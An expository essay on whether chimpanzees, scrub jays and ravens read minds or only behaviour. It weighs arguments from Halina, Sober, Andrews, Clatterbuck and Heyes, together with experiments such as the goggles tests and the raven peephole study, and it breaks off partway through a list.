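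Psychologists have tested chimpanzees in many different arrangements, so the method of agreement can be applied to seeing. According to Halina's summary, chimpanzees treat an onlooker as unable to see food when he faces away from it, when he faces it with his eyes closed, and when an opaque barrier stands in between. In an experiment by Alicia Melis and colleagues, chimpanzees had no looking behaviour to go on and had to take account of what a competitor would be able to see. Halina argues that the animals group these situations together although no observable feature is common to them all. She also points out that Penn and Povinelli agree that an observer has an `ms` variable if she treats "perceptually disparate behavioural patterns" as the same because they come from the same cognitive state.

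The method can also produce negative results. In 1996, Povinelli and Timothy Eddy reported that chimpanzees were mostly insensitive to whether an experimenter could see them, and that when they seemed sensitive, they were following an observable cue. Most comparative psychologists then agreed that chimpanzees do not understand seeing, until later experiments gave different results.

Halina concedes that a cue common to all the experiments would undermine her case. She denies that there is one, but Lurz has proposed a good candidate, the "direct line of gaze" from the onlooker's eyes to the food. An onlooker lacks it when he turns away, closes his eyes or stands behind a barrier, so it covers every case of not seeing that Halina lists. The cue is abstract, and an animal would need to consider possible lines of gaze as well as actual ones to deal with the experiment by Melis and colleagues.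 But Povinelli and Vonk credit chimpanzees with just this sort of abstraction. The method of agreement eliminates only the cues that researchers have varied independently of seeing. To eliminate this one, researchers would need cases in which the line is clear but the onlooker still doesn't see, for instance because it is dark.

Sceptics might also say that behaviour reading is a serious empirical hypothesis with its own support, not just a null hypothesis. Halina replies that its defenders would then have to say which behavioural rules chimpanzees have and why, and could no longer dismiss an experiment just by writing down a rule that fits it. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, supports this with an example. A runner weighs 50 kilograms before and after a marathon, on a scale that detects only changes of a kilogram or more. The readings are good evidence that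 she did not lose more than five kilograms. They also fit the claim that she did not lose more than half a kilogram, but they are no evidence for it, because the scale could have given the same readings if she had lost more. Following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, Halina calls a test of a hypothesis severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it, had it been false. She argues that experiments on mindreading severely test the mindreading hypothesis but not the behaviour-reading hypothesis.

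Halina is right that fitting the data is not enough to support behaviour reading. But the mindreading hypothesis also has trouble meeting her standard. The usual 5% significance threshold guards against mistaking a chance difference between conditions for a real one, but not against mistaking a difference produced by behaviour reading for one produced by mindreading. If chimpanzees are good behaviour readers, they will pass most of these experiments whether or not they read minds, so the experiments are not severe tests of mindreading. Halina thinks it unlikely that so many predictions would come true if the animals could not read minds. How unlikely it is depends on how good chimpanzees are at reading behaviour, which is the matter in dispute.

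### What a theory lets its owner predict

Hempel answered his own dilemma by arguing that scientists should keep theoretical terms even if they could replace them, because theories with such terms serve the aims of science better. Halina says the same of hypotheses about mindreading, and thinks that they currently serve researchers better than their rivals do. Hempel later had doubts about how he had set up the problem. In *On Hempel on Hempel*, Lutz quotes Hempel's remark that the picture of theories he had relied on was misleading, though "not strictly untenable".

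Halina's answer concerns what researchers gain from their hypotheses, and leaves open what a chimpanzee would gain from a concept of seeing. Clatterbuck (2018), in *The Logical Problem and the Theoretician's Dilemma*, considers what the thinker gains. She discusses the view that humans became unusual by acquiring an ability to theorise, much as scientists do. Defenders of this view use the logical problem to argue that animals do not theorise. Clatterbuck observes that this argument is so similar to Hempel's that it threatens to make theories unnecessary for humans too, which would make it hard to see how the new ability helped them.

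According to Clatterbuck, a theory is useful because it lets the thinker extrapolate. Within a single domain, the thinker redescribes a regularity in theoretical terms and applies it to cases she has not observed. A chimpanzee might redescribe "dominants who watched through the door take the food" as "dominants who saw it take the food", and so predict that dominants who watched through the window will take it too. Across domains, the thinker redescribes two regularities as instances of the same relation and infers that what holds in one domain holds in the other. A chimpanzee who had learned in contests over food that screens stop others from seeing might use a screen to conceal a mating, although nobody had ever rewarded her for it.

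There is a quick objection from probability theory. Let `E` be the evidence so far, `t` the theory and `N` a new event that the theory entails. Then `N` is true whenever `t` is, and so:

`Pr(N | E) ≥ Pr(t | E)`

Suppose the evidence makes the theory 60% probable, and the new event is certain if the theory is true and has a 30% chance if it is false. The event then has a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%. This is higher than the theory's probability, so a thinker who cares only about prediction could apparently skip the theory and predict the event directly from the evidence.

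The inequality is correct, and it shows that a prediction can draw support from a theory less credible than the prediction itself. But it only relates two probabilities, and the thinker still needs a way to find them. In the example, the 72% came from a calculation that used the theory. A chimpanzee whose only evidence comes from open doors, and who has no idea that connects doors with windows, could not calculate it. Clatterbuck's proposal therefore survives only as a claim about computation and learning. Theoretical concepts give a thinker no extra evidence, but they can help a thinker with limited experience work out what the evidence supports. Extrapolation across domains is the better place to look for this, because a rule learned in one domain is less likely to cover the other already. Researchers would still have to explain how an animal discovers that two domains share a relation.

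### A rival that made its own predictions

Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers complained in 2013 that the behaviour-rule account is "only capable of 'predicting' new findings after they are discovered". Lurz's recipe can produce a rival account in advance, but it takes the rival's predictions from the mindreading hypothesis, so no result can favour the rival over that hypothesis. To count as a competitor in Halina's sense, an account without mindreading has to make at least one prediction of its own.

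There is one for scrub jays, birds of the crow family that hide food and retrieve it later. If another bird watches a jay hiding worms, the jay often moves them once it is alone. It looks as though the jay realises that the onlooker knows where they are. But van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, reproduced the behaviour with a computer model that attributes nothing to anyone. Their "virtual bird" has a memory adapted from a model of human memory, in which recent and repeated events leave stronger traces. It has one social rule that it is supposed to have learned earlier, a preference for hiding food far from others. The rest depends on stress:

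1. An onlooker makes the virtual bird stressed, and a dominant onlooker more so than a subordinate one.
2. Stress makes it dig up worms it has just hidden and hide them again elsewhere.
3. It now remembers hiding food in many places that are empty.
4. When it comes back alone, it searches some of these places and finds nothing, which causes more stress.
5. This stress makes it hide again the worms that it does find.

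The virtual birds matched the real ones in simulations of two published experiments. They moved more worms after hiding them in front of an onlooker than in private, and more after a dominant had watched than after a subordinate had. They also moved a larger share of the worms they had hidden close to the onlooker. When they returned to move the worms, they had no memory of whether anyone had watched them, or who. Van der Vaart and her colleagues had adjusted the model's settings to match the real birds, so the match is weak evidence. But they also listed four predictions. Birds that move more worms on their return should already have moved more while being watched. They should start only after several failed searches, and should move proportionally more from emptier trays. Finally, any source of stress should have the same effect as an onlooker, even one that involves no other bird, such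 as an experimenter stealing the hidden food.

Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested the last of these on eight jays. Each bird hid up to 20 peanuts in a tray, and the experimenters then secretly removed them all. The bird next received 40 new peanuts, an empty new tray and either the tray it had used or a familiar one in which it had never had food to hide. According to the model, finding the peanuts gone should have stressed the bird and made it hide more. The jays hid about the same number in both conditions, but they had noticed the loss, because they put a smaller proportion into the tray they had used than into the other familiar one.

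Thom and Clayton also let the jays hide peanut halves in a single tray, some in front of another bird and some in private, and marked the halves to tell the two sets apart. When the jays could later move the halves, they took out a higher proportion of those they had hidden while being watched. The model does not easily explain this, because it predicts that failed searches make a bird move whatever lies nearby, and both sets were in the same tray.

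With only eight birds, the experiment could have missed a small effect of theft. Thom and Clayton also measured how many new peanuts the birds hid, not how many old ones they moved, because the model treats the two as the same. They acknowledge that they did not count how often the jays hid each item while being watched, so stress may have affected that behaviour. Even so, the model failed a test it could have passed. The result does not show that the jays are mindreaders, since a bird that remembers which food it hid in another's presence, and has a rule about moving such food, would have done the same. But it does answer the charge that accounts without mindreading can never be specific enough to fail a test.

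### Adult humans

Neither Halina's four steps nor the redundancy derivation depends on the subjects being animals. Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, extends the argument to infants, who cannot say whether they are thinking about anyone's mind, and to adults whenever they predict what somebody will do without commenting on it. She stresses that Povinelli does not go this far. What adults say shows that they can attribute mental states, but not that they are doing so when they step aside for someone in a corridor.

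Borg argues that adults could not get by on behaviour reading alone, partly because they need to think about minds to learn behavioural rules. Suppose a hungry person leaves the food in front of him. This could be evidence against the rule that hungry people eat what they are given, or for the rule that people leave food they dislike. To decide which, an observer has to consider whether the person likes the food. A sceptic can replace "dislikes it" with "has refused it before", but this doesn't help with someone the observer has never seen refuse anything.

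Character and background knowledge raise a similar difficulty. In one of Borg's examples, Karthik comes in from exercise, sweating, and fills a glass with water. The night before, he and the observer watched a television programme which claimed that sugared water is the best drink after exercise. The observer predicts that he will carry the glass to the sugar, although his behaviour so far suggests that he is about to drink. Speech is harder still for a pure behaviour reader, who might try to rely on the rule that people do what they say they will do. Someone who says "Can we stop? I'm hungry" outside a bakery has not said that she will go in. On many theories of language, her companion has to work out her meaning from her intentions. Borg also disputes that behaviour reading is the simpler explanation.

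These examples do not escape Halina's dilemma. Once someone has explained why Karthik goes for the sugar, a sceptic can write down a rule about people who have recently heard advice about drinks, but it is hard to believe that the observer had that rule beforehand. Borg allows that a tennis player may read a serve from tiny bodily cues without thinking about the server's mind at that moment, though she insists that the player must still take the server to be playing tennis and not trying to hit him with the ball. If merely being able to redescribe a case in behavioural terms counted against mindreading, it would count against mindreading in the tennis player, Karthik's friend and the sceptic. Povinelli and Vonk believe that humans represent mental states, so they need the version of the demand that concerns what a particular creature can compute from its experience.

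## What one mental variable does that many behavioural rules do not

A chimpanzee can predict more from limited experience if she has fewer separate things to learn, and representing what others see or know might reduce that number. Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, starts from the premise that a mindreader has to work from behaviour and its context, a premise Povinelli and Vonk later used against chimpanzee mindreading. Whiten infers that mindreading is a special kind of behaviour reading, in a broad sense of that term, and asks what makes it special.

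*A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading* (Hoffman, 2003) summarises Whiten's view that mental states work like intervening variables, meaning single inner states that each stand between many different cues and many different responses. Whiten concedes that some behaviourist explanation can replace the mentalist one at every level of sophistication, but he thinks the mentalist explanation becomes more economical as behaviour gets more complex.

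Sober's *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* refers to Whiten's discussion of thirst, a standard example of an intervening variable. A rat that has gone without water or eaten dry food will drink more and work harder for water. One could link each cause to each effect separately, or say that both causes make the rat thirsty and that thirst has both effects. In mindreading, the variable is a state of the observer, such as her judgement that a rival sees the food.

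### Counting the links

Suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee knows five signs that the dominant male cannot see what she is doing: he has turned his back, closed his eyes, gone behind a wall, lain down in tall grass, or pulled a sack over his head. Suppose also that she does four things differently on these occasions: she takes food he would claim, mates with a male he would chase away, leaves out her usual submissive greeting, and slaps the ground to get his attention before begging from him.

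If she has only separate rules, she needs one for every pairing of a sign with a response, or 5 × 4 = 20 rules. A drawing would have five dots on the left, four on the right, and a line from each left dot to each right dot. But perhaps all five signs put her into the same state, and that state leads to all four responses. The drawing then has another dot in the middle, with five lines running into it and four running out, or 5 + 4 = 9 lines.

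| What she has to connect | Separate rules | One intervening variable |
|---|---|---|
| Five cues, four responses | 20 links | 9 links |
| A sixth cue | 4 more | 1 more |
| A fifth response, with five cues | 5 more | 1 more |
| Two cues, two responses | 4 links | 4 links |

The variable reduces the number of links only when there are enough cues and responses. It also makes the chimpanzee using it less flexible. A dominant lying in tall grass may be unable to see food on the ground but still have a good view of two chimpanzees on a branch. Separate rules can handle these cases differently, whereas a single state that means "he can't see" will lead her to treat them alike until she learns to tell them apart.

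### How an intervening variable would show itself

The difference should be easiest to see when she learns something new. Suppose keepers put up a tinted panel that nobody can see through, and she learns this in contests over food. If she has an intervening variable, she should also immediately skip the greeting when the dominant is behind the panel, although nobody has ever rewarded her for doing so. With separate rules, she would have to learn about the panel four times. This transfer is Clatterbuck's extrapolation across domains. It works only for responses that the variable already controls, so a failure to transfer would not show that she lacks the variable.

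A correction should spread in the same way. If the keepers replace the panel with clear glass and the dominant charges at her when she takes food in front of it, all four responses should change together. A chimpanzee with separate rules would become more careful about food but go on mating in full view.

These predictions give a definite meaning to the claim that the variable has a causal role. On the interventionist account of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first, while holding fixed everything else that affects the second, would change the second. If the chimpanzee's state has the causal role that Whiten's proposal gives it, switching it from "he can see" to "he can't see", without changing anything she perceives or remembers, should change all four responses. A chimpanzee with twenty separate rules has no single state that could be switched to change them all.

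This is compatible with the earlier result that an `ms` variable carries no information beyond the observer's perceptions and memories, because an intervention sets the variable to a value they would not have produced. Researchers cannot set such a variable directly in a chimpanzee, so they have to change what she learns about a cue and see how many of her responses change as a result.

Researchers can also look for correlations between responses. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, explains that data on how often one situation leads to one response cannot show whether an intermediate variable connects them. Data on two responses may show whether the situation affects both through a shared variable or affects each separately. He proposes combining two experiments by Melis and colleagues. In one, which Fitzpatrick describes in *The Primate Mindreading Controversy*,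 a chimpanzee could steal food from an experimenter's booth by reaching through an opaque or a transparent tunnel. The experimenter stared straight ahead and could have seen an arm only in the transparent tunnel. Chimpanzees preferred the opaque tunnel from the first trial, but had no preference when the experimenter had left. In the other experiment, they had to choose between a noisy and a quiet trapdoor, and usually chose the quiet one.

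In Sober's version, each animal does both tasks in quick succession. According to *Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews 2016), a behaviour reader has one rule about tunnels and another about noise, so researchers should not be able to predict her choice in one task from her choice in the other. A mindreader can connect the two tasks because the experimenter might notice her in both. If she is thinking about that during one task, she is more likely to be thinking about it during the next.

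The effect could be hard to detect. Suppose the chimpanzee thinks about being noticed in 60% of sessions, and in those sessions makes the right choice 90% of the time in each task. In the other sessions she chooses at random. She will be right 74% of the time in each task, and will get both right in about 59% of sessions, compared with about 55% if her choices in the two tasks were independent. Researchers would need roughly 200 sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting this correlation between the tasks at the usual 5% level. They would also have to exclude other common causes. A chimpanzee who is alert one morning may do better at both tasks, and if the researchers pool their animals, differences in learning speed alone will produce a correlation.

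### What the variable stands for

The sceptic could still reply to even a perfect result, because the variable itself could be a behavioural abstraction. Lurz's "direct line of gaze" would connect all five signs in the example to all four responses. Bennett had made a similar suggestion about primates that hide things from one another. In *Thoughts about Thoughts*, he finds it plausible that many animals have a "physicalistic notion of line of sight", based on how near another animal is and whether anything is in the way.

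Andrews proposes detection as a concept that, unlike line of gaze, applies to the noisy trapdoor. Detecting something means responding to its presence or absence, so litmus paper detects acid without having a mind. A chimpanzee might have learned that she gets to keep food when others do not detect her, whether because she is behind a rock or because she has suppressed her food call. She would then choose the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor for the same reason, so her choices would be correlated. Andrews concludes that Sober's experiment would not distinguish between the two hypotheses as Povinelli and Vonk describe them, since their behaviour reader has a rich and unified knowledge of behaviour.

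The pattern of links does not determine what the variable represents. Relabelling the middle dot from "he can't see" to "he has no clear line of gaze" leaves the nine links, the transfer to new cases and the correlations unchanged. The same issue came up over registration, a simple relative of belief in Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly's account of minimal mindreading. They count registration as mental because it is an intervening variable in Whiten's sense. A contributor to the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"* replies that this does not help, because an observer could track registration from configurations of behavioural and situational cues.

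Fitzpatrick doubts that any behavioural concept could explain everything that a concept of seeing explains. It would have to be broad enough to account for how flexibly chimpanzees respond, but not so broad that they could hardly have acquired it, and it must not turn out to be a mental concept itself. Line of gaze meets these standards quite well, since one can define it geometrically, but it covers only vision. Detection covers hearing too, but something that lets an animal respond to food by sight or sound, and then guides what it does, starts to resemble a perceptual state. A sceptic who keeps broadening the concept to fit new experiments may end up attributing to chimpanzees much of what her opponents attribute to them.

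To add what the links leave out, Clatterbuck suggests looking for a variable that makes one response more likely and another less likely, even though the circumstances look alike. For example, a chimpanzee who thinks that a rival can see the food should be less inclined to reach for it, while one who thinks that a friendly keeper can see it should be more inclined to beg. This would rule out variables such as a general sense of danger, which should make her hold back in both cases. But a chimpanzee who tracks whether someone has a clear line of gaze, and who can tell rivals from keepers, would show the same contrast. Whether each link is positive or negative further limits what the variable could be, but doesn't make it mental. What would make it mental is a question about content, and answering it requires an account of representation as well as a causal graph.

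### Simpler for whom?

Both sides also appeal to simplicity, but Fitzpatrick points out that they measure it differently. Tomasello and Call, who argued in 2006 that the sceptic needs a different rule for nearly every experiment, judge simplicity by how many of the results one concept can unify. Povinelli and Vonk judge it by how many kinds of representation the animal must have. One could also prefer the less sophisticated process, or prefer the same process in chimpanzees as in humans because the species are closely related, but these two standards support opposite conclusions.

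Cecilia Heyes called such arguments "procrastination" in 1998 and asked for "more strong experiments, not more weak arguments". Her impatience is reasonable, because an account that is simpler for a researcher to state need not describe a mind that is simpler for an animal to have. The researcher already has the concept of seeing and can use it to shorten a list of behavioural rules, but a chimpanzee has to acquire the concept first and may find twenty crude rules easier. The best candidates for mindreading are primates and crows, which have large brains. This would be odd if mindreading were only a way to save mental resources, though less odd if the mental variable is easy to use but hard to discover.

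Fitzpatrick thinks that Tomasello and Call's argument survives if it is taken to be about learning. The problem with a long list of rules is then that the animal had no plausible way to acquire them, rather than that the list is long. His example is an earlier food-competition experiment, by Hare and colleagues in 2000, in which one piece of food was in the open and the other was behind a barrier on the subordinate chimpanzee's side. Subordinates preferred the hidden piece when the barrier was opaque but had no preference when it was transparent. They had probably never competed around transparent barriers, so a behaviour reader should have had no rule for them. A mindreader could work out that the dominant saw both pieces. Saying that the rule is innate does not help much, because transparent barriers were not common where chimpanzees evolved.

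The argument is sound in principle, but this result supports it only weakly. A chimpanzee who knew nothing about transparent barriers, and so ignored them, would also show no preference. An experiment would favour mindreading only if a new cue made the subject do something she would not otherwise have done.

### Snipping a variable or editing it

In his work on the debate, Sober represents the two hypotheses as causal chains. In the notation below, "he" is the dominant and "she" is the subordinate:

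`his behaviour → her beliefs about his behaviour → her beliefs about his mind → her behaviour`

`his behaviour → her beliefs about his behaviour → her behaviour`

The second chain looks more parsimonious because it leaves out a variable. Sober distinguishes two versions of Ockham's razor, which apply when there is evidence for one claim and none for another. The "razor of silence" is to suspend judgement about the second claim, and the "razor of denial" is to reject it, which Sober regards as unjustified. So even if the subordinate's behavioural beliefs are enough to explain what she does, that is no reason to conclude that she has no beliefs about the dominant's mind.

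Andrews objects to how the two chains are distinguished. Both contain an intervening variable, since everyone agrees that chimpanzees form general categories of behaviour. In her view, the mindreading hypothesis changes the content of this shared variable rather than adding one that a sceptic could remove. She also argues that knowing certain behavioural regularities just is knowing about mental states, and that anyone who defines mental states by what they do should find this hard to deny. Penn and Povinelli's own criterion for an `ms` variable comes close to defining them that way.

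If Andrews is right, evidence for a sufficiently rich intervening variable is evidence for mindreading, and the sceptic cannot demand a further sign that the variable is mental. But some variables are not rich enough. A state that only registers whether a straight line from eye to food is clear would not be a concept of seeing, because seeing also depends on light and working eyes, and seeing leaves the onlooker knowing something afterwards. The disagreement is therefore better described as editing than as snipping, though describing it that way doesn't resolve it.

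### Fit and the number of parameters

Statisticians have a more exact way to weigh simplicity. A model with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, can fit past data more closely, but some of what it fits is chance. Hirotugu Akaike proved that, under fairly general assumptions, one can estimate how well a model will predict new data as follows:

`score = log-likelihood − number of parameters`

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model, with its best-fitting parameters, assigns to the data. A higher value means a better fit.

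Sober applies this to the experiments by Hare and colleagues. His mindreading model has two parameters, the chance that a subordinate takes food she thinks the dominant has seen and the chance that she takes food she thinks he has not. His behaviour-reading model has six, two each for opaque barriers, transparent barriers and the dominant's presence when the food was hidden. The behaviour-reading model fits better, but it scores higher only if its log-likelihood is greater by more than four, which means it makes the data more than about 55 times as probable.

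To estimate the parameters, Sober assumes that the situation completely determines what the subordinate believes. This conflicts with his proposal to combine the tunnels and trapdoors. If her belief never varies while the situation stays the same, it cannot make her choices correlated, so the two arguments can't both apply to the same experiment. Sober also says he is not committed to his six-parameter model being the best a behaviour reader could have. A sceptic can write a behaviour-reading model with two parameters, one for when the subordinate thinks the dominant had a clear line of gaze to the food and one for when she does not, and the mindreading model then loses its advantage.

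Clatterbuck (2015), in *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models*, argues that Sober's approach does not answer the logical problem, but that one can answer it by applying model selection to the chimpanzee's own models of behaviour. The chimpanzee also has to predict new cases from a limited sample, and so she can also fit her past experience too closely. An invented example shows how this might work. She has watched dominants on ten occasions in each of three situations:

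| Why he could not see the food | Times he went for it | Estimate from a separate rule | Estimate from one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| His back was turned | 1 of 10 | 10% | 20% |
| He was behind a wall | 2 of 10 | 20% | 20% |
| His eyes were shut | 3 of 10 | 30% | 20% |

The three separate rules fit her experience better than the single variable, with a log-likelihood of −14.4 against −15.0. Subtracting one point per parameter, three for the rules and one for the variable, gives scores of −17.4 and −16.0. The variable now scores higher, because the differences between the situations could easily be chance. If she had watched a hundred occasions of each kind, with the same percentages, the scores would be −146.6 and −151.1, and the rules would score higher. The variable is therefore most useful to an animal with little experience of each situation. Evolution could favour a brain that groups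 situations together when it has seen few examples of each, so the animal need not calculate any scores.

Clatterbuck concludes that mindreading models have an adaptive advantage. This answers the demand for unique causal work better than an appeal to the researcher's convenience does, because it identifies something the animal herself would gain. But the arithmetic would be the same if the column were headed "no clear line of gaze" instead of "could not see". Andrews makes the related argument, against Sober, that chimpanzees who live in groups will have had the same learning history whether they read minds or behaviour, so the two accounts may have to posit equally many learned contingencies. Model selection gives an animal a reason to have an intervening variable, but that variable need not be a mental one unless grouping cases by what others see or know predicts better than any behavioural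 grouping she could have formed.

### Explaining instead of predicting

In all these proposals, the advantage of mindreading lies in prediction. Andrews argued in 2005 that it may lie elsewhere, because people predict one another in many ways without attributing beliefs and desires. Someone who hears that a family is very pious may expect them to pray before dinner, without having met them or thought about what they believe. People also assume that others will do what they themselves would do. On Andrews's view, people attribute mental states mainly to explain behaviour, especially when it violates their expectations.

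This fits Povinelli and Vonk's reinterpretation hypothesis, which holds that humans acquired a way to explain, in mental terms, behaviour they could already predict. A behaviour reader who sees a subordinate shrink from a dominant's display can learn that shrinking follows such displays. A mindreader can also think that the subordinate shrinks because he is afraid.

Andrews proposes a test using a bucket with a visor. A chimpanzee wears the bucket and finds that she can see through the visor. Out of her sight, the experimenter swaps it for an identical-looking bucket with an opaque visor, and a second chimpanzee puts it on. He behaves strangely, unlike earlier wearers. If the first chimpanzee wonders whether he can see, she may examine the bucket.

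The chimpanzee might also examine it simply because something seems to be wrong with it. Andrews concedes this in a footnote and adds that no one experiment is likely to be decisive. No single response would count as passing, so experimenters would have to interpret what the chimpanzee does. Her blog post *Explaining without language* presents the search for explanations as another source of evidence, to be combined with evidence from prediction. Andrews also thinks that verbal children would be easier subjects, because experimenters could ask them why someone did something and compare the children's answers with their predictions.

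Andrews is right that researchers have neglected explanation, but studying it does not avoid the logical problem. If the chimpanzee decides that the other animal could not see, this should affect what she expects next, for instance that he will walk normally once the bucket is off. A sceptic can then propose that she expected this because she thought the bucket was stopping him from doing things. If her explanation affects neither her expectations nor anything else she does, no experiment on an animal without language could detect it. Explanation may still be the main use of mental concepts in humans, who can state their explanations and argue about them. In chimpanzees, the evidence would have to come from what they look for and what they do afterwards, and a behavioural rule could in principle account for both.

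## Tests that rely on the subject's own experience of seeing

In most of the chimpanzee experiments described so far, the subject could observe something about the other individual, such as which way he was facing, that predicted what he would do. In 1998, Heyes proposed a test without any such cue. The subject looks through an unfamiliar object and finds out whether it blocks her view. She then meets another individual with the same object in front of his eyes. If she has never watched anyone behave with it, she can predict what he will do only from her own experience of looking through it.

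### Why the cue has to be arbitrary

An older experiment shows the problem these tests are meant to avoid. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes how Povinelli and two colleagues trained chimpanzees in 1990 to find food under one of four cups. One trainer, the "Knower", was in the room when the food was hidden, and another, the "Guesser", came in afterwards. Each then pointed to a cup. Two chimpanzees learned to choose the Knower's cup, but perhaps only because the Knower had been in the room. The researchers therefore kept the Guesser in the room too, with a bag over his head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees still preferred the Knower's cup, but in the first five they chose at random. They had probably learned a new rule about bags during the test.

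The goggles test uses two pairs of goggles that look the same from outside except for their colour. One pair is transparent and the other opaque, and the animal tries on both before meeting others who are wearing them. Povinelli and Vonk adapted the idea for chimpanzees who beg from people. The chimpanzee tries on two buckets of different colours, one with a visor she can see through and one with a visor she can't, and then chooses between two people wearing the buckets. To pass by mindreading, she has to get through three steps:

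1. She learns that she can see when she has the red bucket on and can't when she has the blue one on.
2. She applies this to the two people, and concludes that the one in the red bucket can see and the one in the blue bucket can't.
3. She expects only the person who can see her to respond, and begs from that person.

Suppose the red bucket is transparent for half the chimpanzees and the blue one is transparent for the other half. All of them then face the same scene, with one person wearing a red bucket and one wearing a blue bucket. If the two groups beg from different people, neither the scene nor anything they have learned by watching others can explain the difference.

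Passing the test would not refute Penn and Povinelli's substitution argument, because what the chimpanzee remembers about wearing the red bucket is one of her own first-person states. The test can only help answer the narrower question of whether this particular chimpanzee could have passed without thinking about what others see.

Heyes has also sketched a more sensitive version for ravens, which compete with one another for hidden food. Each raven would learn from its own experience that it can see through one screen, say one with a red border, but not through another with a blue border. It would then compete with a bird that had been behind one of the screens when the food was hidden. For half of the ravens, the competitor would be more likely to get food if it had been behind the red screen, as expected of a bird that had seen the food being hidden. For the other half, the researchers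 would reverse this. Ravens that attribute seeing to others should learn the first arrangement faster than the second.

Such experiments are hard to run. Colour must be the only visible difference between the objects, the subjects must never see anyone else react to them, and the subjects must not come to dislike the colour of the one that blocks their view. Heyes suspects that researchers have little incentive to take these precautions when easier methods are more likely to produce results that look positive.

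### Infants and chimpanzees

Vonk and Povinelli reported a pilot version with chimpanzees in 2011 and found no evidence of mindreading. By Heyes's account, they tested only two or three animals and gave each 16 to 24 trials. If each trial is a choice between two people, a chimpanzee that is right 70% of the time has only about a 42% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right, the lowest score that is significant at the 5% level. So the negative result is weak evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability.

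In 2008, Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks published a positive result with 18-month-old infants, which Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues summarise in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024). Some infants played with an ordinary blindfold, and others with a trick blindfold that looked opaque but that the wearer could see through. When a blindfolded adult then turned towards a toy, the infants who had worn the trick blindfold followed her gaze more than the others did. Infants who ignored the blindfold, or who thought that anything over the eyes stops people from seeing, would have behaved the same whichever kind they had worn, so the infants' own experience must have made the difference. Atsushi Senju and colleagues used the same idea to test false belief in infants in 2011, as did Fumihiro Kano and colleagues with apes in 2019.

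Lonardo and colleagues also describe two versions that Katharina Karg and colleagues tried with chimpanzees in 2015. In one, an experimenter wore a mask. The chimpanzees knew whether its wearer could see through it, but this knowledge made no difference to whether they followed her gaze. In the other, the chimpanzees could steal food from boxes. Both lids looked opaque to them during the test, but they had learned that one was see-through from where the experimenter would be. They preferred to steal from under the lid she could not see through.

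The two results are compatible, because an animal may look where another's head is pointing out of habit, whereas an animal that is stealing has a reason to care who can see. But if success in either task would have counted as evidence of mindreading, using two tasks made a false positive more likely. The result with the boxes is the best evidence from this kind of test that chimpanzees apply their own experience of seeing to others, and it would be much more convincing if another laboratory replicated it.

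### Ravens and a peephole

In 2011, Thomas Bugnyar tested whether ravens keep track of which competitor has seen which piece of food. An experimenter buried cheese in two places, with a different raven present each time. When the subject later faced one of these competitors, it tended to go first for the cheese buried in that competitor's presence. It did not do so if a curtain had hidden the cheese from the competitor while leaving the competitor in view.

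Heyes considers this the best experimental work on animal mindreading since 1990, but offers an explanation that involves neither mindreading nor a behavioural rule. Memories are easier to recall in circumstances like those in which they formed. The sight of a competitor might therefore remind a raven where food went when that competitor was last in view, and do so less well if a curtain had framed the competitor the first time. Heyes calls such explanations "submentalising". She gives another example from research on adults, who are slower to count the dots in a picture if a human figure in it faces only some of them. An arrow slows them just as much, which suggests that the effect may not depend on representing what the figure sees.

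Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, removed the competitor. They worked with ten hand-reared ravens in two adjoining rooms, separated by a wall with windows that the experimenters could cover. They first compared how the ravens hid food when another raven could watch through the open windows with how they hid it when the windows were covered and they could only hear the other raven. With the windows open, the ravens finished hiding their food sooner and went back less often to improve the hiding places, which makes sense if being seen to touch a hiding place gives it away.

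The ravens then learned about a two-centimetre-wide peephole in one of the covers. An experimenter in the next room called the bird by name and showed it a piece of cheese through the hole. Once the bird was looking, the experimenter buried the cheese and opened the door so the bird could come and dig it up. Nine ravens learned to find the cheese within 30 seconds. The tenth seemed scared of the peepholes and took no further part.

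During the test, the windows stayed covered, one peephole was open, and a hidden loudspeaker in the empty room next door played sounds that a raven had made there earlier. The ravens finished hiding their food sooner than they had with the peepholes shut and a real raven next door. All nine must have done this, because the reported statistic is the most extreme possible with nine birds. They also went back less often to improve their hiding places. Both differences were significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons.

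Bugnyar and colleagues conclude that the ravens treated the open peephole as a place from which another bird might be watching, and so were not just reading behaviour. They add that the ravens' behaviour does not fit the stress model van der Vaart and her colleagues proposed for scrub jays, which predicts that a bird will return to its food more often if it is watched.

They also report no significant difference between the peephole trials and those in which a raven could watch through the windows. With nine birds, this does not show that the ravens treated the two situations alike. The *p*-value for hiding time was 0.08 after correction and would have been about 0.03 without it. The ravens also failed to use the peephole's narrow field of view. They hid an average of 2.78 pieces of food outside it and 1.78 inside it, a difference that could easily be chance. They may have known that somebody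 could be watching but been unable to work out what a watcher would see.

Emery and Clayton (2016), in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, admire the experiment but have several reservations. They say that the researchers chose their two measures after the fact, and that the ravens' use of more obvious ways of protecting food did not differ between conditions. They add that the peepholes were so low that a raven might have seen that nobody was there, and that the ravens may have been reacting to the strangeness of hearing a bird they could not see. Bugnyar and colleagues anticipate this last point, and reply that a frightened raven would have become cautious in general, whereas these ravens still went back to look at their hiding places and only avoided touching them. That is a reasonable answer, but the experiment had no trials that tested it directly by playing the same recordings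 with both peepholes shut.

Kuznar, Pavlic and colleagues (2020), in *Deconstructing the Raven's Theory of Mind*, a critique that Povinelli co-wrote, explain the results without seeing. In their account, the raven reasons as follows:

1. There is a raven next door, because I can hear it.
2. From some places next door there is an unobstructed path to where I am.
3. The raven could be in one of those places.
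4. So I should go back to my food less often.

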